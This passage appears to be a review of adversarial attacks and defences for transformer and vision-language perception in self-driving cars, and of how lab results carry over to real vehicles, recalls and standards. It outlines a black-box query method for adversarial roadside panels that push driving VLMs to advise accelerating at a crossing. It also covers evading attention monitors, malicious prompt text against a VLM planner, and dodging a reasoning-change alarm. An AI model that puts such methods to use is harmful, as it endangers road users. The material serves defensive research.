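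Style transfer is an alternative that takes less compute because it needs no attacks during training. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) repaints regions of the training images in other styles, so that texture becomes a less reliable cue. This made both CNNs and SegFormer more robust to attacks on Cityscapes, but the only attack used was single-step FGSM, which is a weak test.

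### Why driving images make it so expensive

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Croce and colleagues needed five steps, which means six times as much. A nuScenes frame has 29 times as many pixels as a standard ImageNet input, and the frames from a car's six cameras together have 172 times as many. One five-step adversarial update on all six frames therefore processes about 1,000 times as many pixels as an ordinary update on one ImageNet image. With global attention, the difference in computation is even larger. Even for testing, Halmosi and colleagues halved the width and height of the Cityscapes frames.

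Starting from a robust backbone saves much of this computation, since many driving models can share one backbone. The final training still needs to include attacks on the full-size images.

Filtering the image before it reaches the network takes almost no effort by comparison, but it works poorly. In tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on the shadowed signs by a further 12 points for YOLOv5 and 8 for the small ViT. The best filter, which stores colours less precisely, raised the ViT's accuracy by 2.3 points. Such filters remove fine detail that the network needs to recognise a small sign, but they leave a broad shadow mostly intact. Croce and colleagues point out that denoising defences for segmentation had been tested only against weak attacks, and that stronger tests had already defeated similar defences for classifiers.

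### Guarantees by voting

Certified patch defences can prove, for a given image, that no pattern within a patch of a stated size will change the model's prediction. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence.

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) obtain certified robustness to patches by voting. The model classifies many narrow vertical strips of the image separately, with the rest hidden, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch can affect only the votes from strips it touches. This was slow with CNNs, which have to process the blank area around each strip. A ViT can drop the hidden tokens, because attention works with any number of tokens and the position embeddings still encode where the remaining ones belong.

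A cropped traffic sign of 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into 14 strips, each 16 pixels wide and containing 14 tokens. Together, the strips have the same 196 tokens as the whole image, but they need only 14 × 14² = 2,744 attention scores per head and layer instead of 38,416. A square patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, can touch at most three strips, so at worst it switches three strips' votes from the winner to the runner-up.

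| Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit 50" | Worst case with the patch | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 8 to 6 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 7 to 7 | No |
| 9 | 5 | 6 to 8 | No |

The answer is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of strips the patch can touch, which here means more than six votes. A smaller lead doesn't mean that an attack exists, because one pattern would have to make all three strips vote for the same wrong class.

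Strips this narrow often show too little of the sign for the model to recognise it. Wider, overlapping strips give more accurate votes, but the patch touches more of them. If a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at every pixel position, wrapping around at the edge, there are 224 votes. The patch can affect 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them, so "stop" needs a lead of more than 100 votes.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides a small part of the image instead of most of it. It moves a mask across the image so that at least one position covers the whole patch. If the predictions for all positions agree, it accepts the answer. If they don't, it adds a second mask, in each position in turn, to the masked images whose predictions differ from the majority. If the second mask never changes one of those predictions, the first mask probably covered the patch, so the method returns that prediction.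 An image is certified if the classifier is right for every possible pair of masks. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy and could guarantee a correct answer on 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The classifier has to run once per mask position even when the image has no patch, so 36 positions require 36 passes.

That may be practical for a few cropped signs, but it is harder for a whole frame. MohajerAnsari and colleagues dismiss provable defences as too computationally demanding and hard to scale, but some do exist for segmentation, where every pixel is labelled. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) fills in the masked regions before segmenting the image, and certifies 48% of pixels on ADE20K on average against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

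A guarantee also holds only under its assumptions, usually that the attack is a single patch of limited size. A poster that covers 0.5% of the frame at 40 metres covers about 2% at 20 metres, so a defence set for the smaller size loses its guarantee as the car approaches. A sticker on a sign covers roughly the same share of the cropped sign image at any distance, so these defences suit signs better. Voting gives no guarantee against fog or a faint perturbation across the whole image, because both affect every strip.

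### Limiting what one token can take

A patch can also do less damage if the model limits how much attention it attracts. In the earlier example of the half-hidden pedestrian, an attacker's patch with a logit of 8 took 99.6% of the weight and reduced the evidence for a person from 0.70 to 0.003. Gu, Tresp and Qin, who had found ViTs vulnerable to such patches, proposed dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. With a temperature of 4, the patch takes 65% of the weight and the evidence is 0.18. However, the temperature also lowers the evidence on the clean image from 0.70 to 0.51, because the flatter weights take in more of the wall. An attacker who knows the temperature will look for a patch with a logit of 32, which again takes nearly all the weight.

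A fixed cap is harder to evade. If no token may take more than half the weight, the evidence stays at 0.35 however high the patch's logit is, provided its value vector contributes nothing. But the attacker also controls that vector and can fill it with evidence against a person being present, and two patches could take half the weight each. A cap doesn't help against the dispersion attack of Jayasundara and colleagues, which makes all the logits equal and so leaves no large weight to limit.

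The same objection applies to monitoring, which raises an alarm when one token attracts far more attention than usual. This should expose a crude patch, but an attacker who knows about the monitoring can add a penalty to the loss that keeps the patch just below the alarm threshold, although this weakens the attack. False alarms are also likely, because large ViTs concentrate attention on a few background tokens even in ordinary photographs (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023, *Vision Transformers Need Registers*).

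Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound and designed a version that has one. Their version scores tokens by the distance between them and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. But the bound grows with the number of tokens, and multiplying it over many layers makes it far too loose to certify robustness on a street scene.

### Large models and borrowed attacks

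MohajerAnsari and colleagues argue that some models need none of these defences. They fine-tuned six vision-language models (VLMs) to answer which sign an image showed, which way to steer, and whether there was a car. A VLM joins an image encoder, typically a ViT, to a large language model and answers questions about images in text. The table compares how many percentage points of accuracy the VLMs and smaller conventional networks lost under three attacks.

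| Attack | Conventional networks | Six VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow on a traffic sign | 39 (YOLOv5), 73 (small ViT) | 8.6 to 15.8 |
| Dirty-looking patch on the road | 40 (CLRerNet) | 0.3 to 14.3 |
| Camouflage pattern on a car | 35 (YOLOv5) | 0.1 to 7.1 |

The paper summarises this as drops of 33 to 74% for conventional networks and under 8% on average for VLMs. However, its accuracy figures give average drops of 8.7 points for VLMs fine-tuned on one task each and 8.3 points for those trained on all three. The discrepancy is small, and the gap between VLMs and conventional networks remains large.

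The choice of attacks matters more, because other teams had developed all three against conventional systems: the shadows against sign classifiers, the road patch against lane-centring networks, and the camouflage against detectors such as YOLOv3. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call the attacks "unseen" because they were not used in training, and don't describe optimising any of them to fool the VLMs. Their results therefore measure how well existing attacks transfer. The ViTs that Mahmood and colleagues tested also resisted most perturbations developed against CNNs, but failed completely when attacked directly. A VLM that resists transferred attacks could still fail in the same way.

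Low transfer still has some value, since an attacker who prints a known pattern may fail. But the model must also be fast enough. On a data-centre processor, LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image, while NVILA, the most robust of the six models on two of the three tasks, took 80. Storing LLaVA's weights with 4 bits should have made it suitable for smaller computers, but it raised the time per image to 11.7 seconds.

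### Patches computed for driving models

Several of the same researchers then ran the missing test on other models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked three driving VLMs in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and the attacker controls an advertising panel on a bus shelter beside the road. The attack needs no access to the weights:

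1. Start with a panel of random noise and try 40 slightly altered versions of it.
2. Compare the driving advice that the VLM gives for each version with a target sentence telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear.
3. Shift the panel towards the versions that came closest, and repeat 150 times, for about 6,000 queries in all.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the panel produced the unsafe advice.

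| Panel computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The panels worked in 72 to 84% of cases on the model they were designed to attack, and in 58 to 72% on models the attacker had never queried. A second scene, with a billboard beside a motorway, gave slightly higher figures. Each result comes from five drives of about ten frames, so differences of a few points mean little, but all nine results are far above the single-digit losses in the earlier study.

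When the answers of several VLMs were combined, the attacks still succeeded in 58 to 64% of cases. Fernandez and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the vulnerability to the image encoder and the rest to the language model and the connection between them. Dolphins uses the same CLIP encoder as the LLaVA models that had seemed robust. The tasks and fine-tuning differ, so this doesn't prove that the LLaVA models would fail too, but a larger language model can't recover a pedestrian that is missing from the encoder's output. The experiment took place in a simulator, without a printed panel.

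### Bad weather and bad prompts

Language models do seem to help when images are poor for reasons other than an attack. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) added simulated weather and other corruptions to 5,689 nuScenes frames and had several systems plan the car's path, including UniAD and VAD, which don't use a language model. The figures are collision rates in percent.

| Planner | Clean | Fog | Snow | Words missing from the prompt |
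|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.89 | – |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| The same, adapted during testing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

UniAD has the lowest collision rate in clean conditions but one of the highest in fog and snow. The VLM planners' collision rates vary less across conditions, although in fog the camera-only model is no better than VAD.

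The last column shows a weakness that UniAD and VAD cannot have, because they take no written instructions. Deleting words from the prompt raised the camera-only model's collision rate to six times its normal level. Malicious text made the model with lidar and radar produce no usable path for 2,916 frames, about half the total. The collision rate excludes these frames, so it hardly changed.

Adaptation reduced those 2,916 failures to 32. Beforehand, for each of 32 test samples, the model plans from the cameras alone, from lidar alone and from all sensors together, then trains to reproduce the plan to which it assigns the highest probability. If those samples contain the malicious text, as the description suggests, the model has already trained on the attack it will face. Liao and colleagues don't report how well adaptation works against different wording, or against an attack that makes the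 wrong plan the most probable one. They also computed no pixel attacks, so the benchmark doesn't bear on the result of Fernandez and colleagues.

### When the stated reasoning changes

Some driving models output text explaining their decisions, which might give warning of a failure. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents a vision-language-action model, which outputs a path as well as text. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), an image encoder of 27 transformer blocks feeds a language model of 36 blocks, which generates the reasoning as text before a separate decoder generates the path. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the path more consistent with the reasoning.

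In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the model on 1,996 driving scenes, each altered in eight ways with noise, fog or changes in brightness. The planned path differed from the one for the clean image by 4.1 metres on average when the wording of the model's explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed.

These distances are less alarming than they sound, because each combines the shifts at all 64 points of a path. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points, so if every point moved sideways by the same amount, the result would be √64, or eight, times that amount. A value of 21.8 therefore corresponds to about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 to about half a metre. The average distance from the path actually driven rose only from 2.00 metres to 2.09 in dense fog and 2.30 in the heaviest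 noise. Still, 2.7 metres can put a car in the next lane, and some of the changed explanations were plainly dangerous. In one case the model had been keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, but with noise its explanation became "no critical agent needs attention".

When a changed explanation was used as an alarm, it caught 65% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres on this measure and went off in 10% of the other cases. In the heaviest noise, the false alarm rate rose to 27%. The alarm also needs the explanation for the clean image as a reference, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next instead, but have not tested this. The wording of the explanations gave no warning, since it was just as confident for noisy images as for clean ones.

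Having the model write out its reasoning may improve its driving slightly. When the text was suppressed, path error was about 13% higher on average, and it rose in every condition. Input filters were no more useful here than for traffic signs. None of the six tested made a significant difference, and on average they made mildly degraded cases worse.

These tests do not measure resistance to an attacker, because all eight changes were natural or random. An attacker who knew about the warning could search for a perturbation that moves the path without changing the explanation. Even without such a search, the heaviest noise shifted paths by 8.6 metres on the same measure when the explanation stayed the same. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor in these tests, which is too slow for a car to use the warning in time.

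## How far do laboratory findings carry over to cars on the road?

Most of the results so far come from models tested alone on stored images. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish model-level failures, such as a missed object, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle breaks a functional or safety requirement. They filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance and ended with 21 papers that measured how a vehicle behaved after an attack on its networks. Most of these papers used simulators. They also found little work on why some successful attacks on a model never affect the vehicle.

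### From a missed detection to a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead. If the system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. The system therefore has to recognise the pedestrian within the first 39 metres, and in that distance a camera running at twelve frames a second takes about 34 pictures.

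If a detector missed the pedestrian in 60% of frames and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 34 frames would be 0.6³⁴, or about three in a hundred million. The real chance is higher because fog or a poster beside the road affects every frame in much the same way, so a detector that fails in one frame is likely to fail in the next.

The planner also can't act on every detection, because the car would keep braking for false alarms. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and passes an object to the planner only after it has appeared several times. If the tracker requires four detections in a row, the same detector would start a track in only about 41% of approaches, even if its misses were independent. Once a track exists, though, the tracker can keep predicting the pedestrian's position through frames in which the detector finds nothing.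 Radar or lidar may also detect what the camera missed.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much tracking, planning and control compensate for missed detections. They printed stop signs with attack patterns from earlier studies, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four CNN detectors found them at each distance. They then removed detections at the measured miss rates in a simulator that included the later stages.

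Over the whole approach to the stop sign, the attacks had average success rates between 5 and 71%, depending on the detector. Yet the simulated car obeyed every stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the attacks mostly worked when the car was still too far away for a missed detection to affect whether it stopped. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and at 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to target the distances that determine whether the car stops, the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%.

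The zero probably makes the car look a little better than it is, because the simulation dropped detections at random. Random drops produce fewer long gaps than a pattern that makes the detector fail in frame after frame.

### Do better scores mean better driving?

The standard scores for object detection seem to be a reasonable guide to driving performance. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator. NDS correlated at 0.85 with the driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for infractions, and at 0.91 with the number of collisions. The figures for mAP were 0.81 and 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between mAP and collisions to 0.96. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety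 Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, argue that a score should also reflect an object's speed, size and orientation, and the damage a collision would cause.

The 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end, so part of the correlation just reflects that a car drives worse with a half-trained detector. All of them used lidar and the same planner, and the simulator supplied the location of the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights.

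Scores for planned paths are less reliable. The usual one measures how far a planned path lies from the path a human driver took in a recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant correlation between this error and driving scores in CARLA across seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but a driving score of 38, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and a driving score of 66. A newer score that penalises collisions and leaving the road had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores, though over only eight planners. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 for its best measure.

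Recordings don't capture how steering errors build up, which the VISTA simulator reproduces. Average errors also hide brief mistakes. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models with similar average errors. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that a small network that receives only the car's own motion can match perception-based planners on nuScenes, and that those planners barely get worse when their cameras are blanked. A planner that largely ignores the image will look robust to fog, so these findings weaken the evidence from RoboDriveVLM, whose low collision rates in fog and snow came from paths planned on recorded nuScenes frames.

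### Disturbed images in a moving car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the comparison on a real Volkswagen Passat. They first applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recorded data. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the car's live sensor stream as it drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. A small CNN steered from the camera images, and a separate system found obstacles by clustering lidar points.

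| Disturbance | Average effect on recorded data | On the street, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Completed the route |
| Camera, pixelation | Steering error 0.10 | Steered too far after 72% of the route |
| Camera, high-pass filter | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Lidar, thinned points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route |
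| Lidar, impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Collision |

The steering error is the mean squared difference from the model's output on clean images. By this measure, raindrops changed the steering eight times as much as pixelation did, but the car still finished the route.

In the lidar tests, losing 4% of the detections led to a collision, even though losing a quarter of them did no harm. During the drives, parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this flicker kept the planner from settling on a path. A steady partial loss may be easier for a planner to handle than a rare, intermittent one.

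Neither system contained a transformer, and one 450-metre street is a narrow test. The team could not try their artificial camera fog on the moving car because it took 288 milliseconds to compute for each image. However, retraining the CNN on artificially disturbed images made it more robust to real rain and glare without hurting its ordinary driving, a result that favours laboratory methods.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

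Attacks on cameras matter little if the later stages of a driving system always correct the perception errors they cause. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested whether this happens in the CARLA simulator, using Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving systems that combine camera and lidar data with transformers. One attack blurred the camera images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Others added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can, or faint patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there. None of the attacks altered the lidar data.

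The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. These are the scores for the blur attack:

| System | No attack | Every 11th frame | Every 4th frame | Every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 100 | 36 | 18 | 0.13 |
| Interfuser | 74 | 70 | 26 | 1.5 |

At 20 frames a second, blurring every eleventh frame affects about two frames a second, which was enough to ruin Transfuser's drive. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made Interfuser stop needlessly, so it ran out of time even without an attack.

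Only the largest drops in score mean much, because the test used a single 1,130-metre route and one collision with a vehicle costs 40 points. With stripes of medium strength, Transfuser scored 100 when they appeared in every fourth frame and 22 when they appeared in every eleventh, which must be partly luck. Sahu and colleagues also built a small detector with attention across cameras and frames, and it identified all three attacks without error. But they had trained it on the same three attacks, and their attacker did not know that it existed.

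A test closer to the market used OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. OpenPilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded video. For vehicles within 20 metres, random noise changed OpenPilot's distance estimate by 0.3 metres on average, while the strongest attack changed it by 34 metres. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut that error to 5 metres. But when the image contained only random noise, the same defence shifted the estimates for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by 24 metres.

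Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, examined how errors of this size affect the car. They fed false distances, false steering curves or both directly into OpenPilot in 360 simulated drives. Without any intervention, every drive ended in an accident. They then added a simulated driver and automatic emergency braking.

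Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose the car is doing 50 mph and the vehicle 16 metres ahead is doing 30 mph. The time to collision is 1.8 seconds, which is below the 2.3-second threshold for full braking in the study's system. If an attack adds 38 metres to the measured gap, the calculated time rises to 6.0 seconds. The system starts braking only below 5.9 seconds, so it does not brake.

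| Protection | Accidents prevented, false distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, braking with its own sensor, limits on commands | 100% | 53% | 52% |

With the same perception network, every accident was prevented when there was an independent sensor, but only one in five without it. The sensor did little to prevent accidents caused by false steering, where the car leaves its lane within moments. A driver who reacted in one second instead of 2.5 prevented 78% of those accidents. When both kinds of error occurred, the driver did better alone than with all the protections together, because emergency braking overrode the driver's actions.

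The study measured the consequences of a successful attack but not how likely an attack was to succeed, since nobody had to make a patch work from a moving car. OpenPilot also crashed without any attack, in 10 of 20 drives in one scenario where the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Researchers have tested printed attacks on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

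Published attacks on traffic sign recognition did not generalise well to commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands against attacks designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks worked in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one attack worked every time against one function of one system.

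The researchers think memory is part of the explanation. Once these cars have recognised a sign, they store its type and position until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If it has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, the sign stays hidden in only 35% of approaches. A fake sign needs to be recognised only once, so with a 50% chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed 99.9% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

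These cars were less vulnerable to attacks that hide signs than laboratory scores suggest, but may be more vulnerable to fake signs. The tests used attacks computed on public models, so they don't show what someone with a carmaker's own network could do. They also provide no evidence about transformers in particular, because the manufacturers keep their networks secret.

### What companies disclose about their perception systems

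In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls a combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable. Lidar measures shape and distance, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Detailed maps provide further input when visibility is poor. Waymo has moved from many specialised networks to a few large ones, and a separate onboard system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Like the independent braking in the OpenPilot study, this check avoids leaving safety to a single chain of networks.

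Waymo cites its mileage to argue for using several kinds of sensor, but does not compare its cars with camera-only cars on the same roads. It also has a commercial interest in this argument. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes that people drive with their eyes alone. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, he argues that cameras might be enough to roughly match a human driver, but that a robotaxi service needs more.

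Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and presents its camera-based system, Tesla Vision, as their replacement. Its engineers have argued that roads are built for drivers who rely on sight, and that a second sensor that disagrees with the cameras can make perception worse. The results for fusion models partly support this, since BEVFusion did slightly worse with darkened camera images than a lidar-only version did. But they support Waymo's approach more, because lidar kept detection working through noise and blackouts that disabled the cameras. Tesla warns owners in its manuals that rain, snow, fog and glare can impair its driver assistance.

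At a public event in August 2021, Tesla engineers described a network in which a transformer combined the images from eight cameras into one top-down space, much as BEV models do. This is one of the clearest statements from any carmaker that it uses attention for perception. Tesla has since moved to a network that maps images more directly to driving, and has not published the network's full design. In its account of its lessons, Waymo doesn't say whether its large models use ViTs, CNNs or both.

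Published results on BEVFormer or DETR don't necessarily apply to a particular car. Even if a company uses the same kind of attention, it trains on private data from its own cameras, and differences in training have often affected robustness more than differences in architecture.

### Investigations and recalls

The NHTSA investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the official case closest to the laboratory work on bad weather. A higher mIoU in fog would not show whether the system warns drivers in time, because a system can segment foggy scenes more accurately on average and still fail to detect when visibility is too poor for it to work. The agency counted nine crashes, but a failure rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how many miles the cars under investigation drove in poor visibility.

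The clearest case of a system failing to handle an object is a Waymo recall from May 2025. It covered the software of 1,212 driverless cars, which could run into chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. Waymo had already updated the software by then. Such barriers are thin, so they cover few pixels and return few lidar points. The later recalls over construction zones, closed lanes and police hand signals concern scenes that a car must interpret as well as detect. Three months before the recall involving hand signals, Waymo's August account had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help its cars understand.

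These cases show that extra sensors don't prevent every failure of this kind. They aren't evidence for or against transformers, because the public accounts describe what the vehicles did but not what type of network they used.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera faces a low sun. Developers list the conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, test the known ones, and use further testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for machine learning, including the choice of training data and the evidence that a model is safe. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that both ISO/PAS 8800 and the US standard UL 4600 emphasize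 the link between a model's errors and failures of the whole system. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them. Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver, and manufacturers must show that their systems do this. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, which can include tampering with sensor inputs, but it prescribes no test with adversarial patches. The UN's broader regulation for automated driving systems, drafted over 2024 and 2025, relies mainly on audits, a documented safety case, physical tests and monitoring of cars in use.

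In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before sale. NHTSA can order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2024 it finalised an emergency-braking standard that specifies track tests, some in darkness, with dummy vehicles and dummy pedestrians.

None of these rules sets a minimum mIoU in fog, a maximum calibration error or a required accuracy under projected gradient descent. The braking tests measure whether the whole car stops, which is closer to measuring safety. However, they cover few scenes, all in dry, clear weather, and manufacturers know in advance what the dummy will look like and where it will stand.
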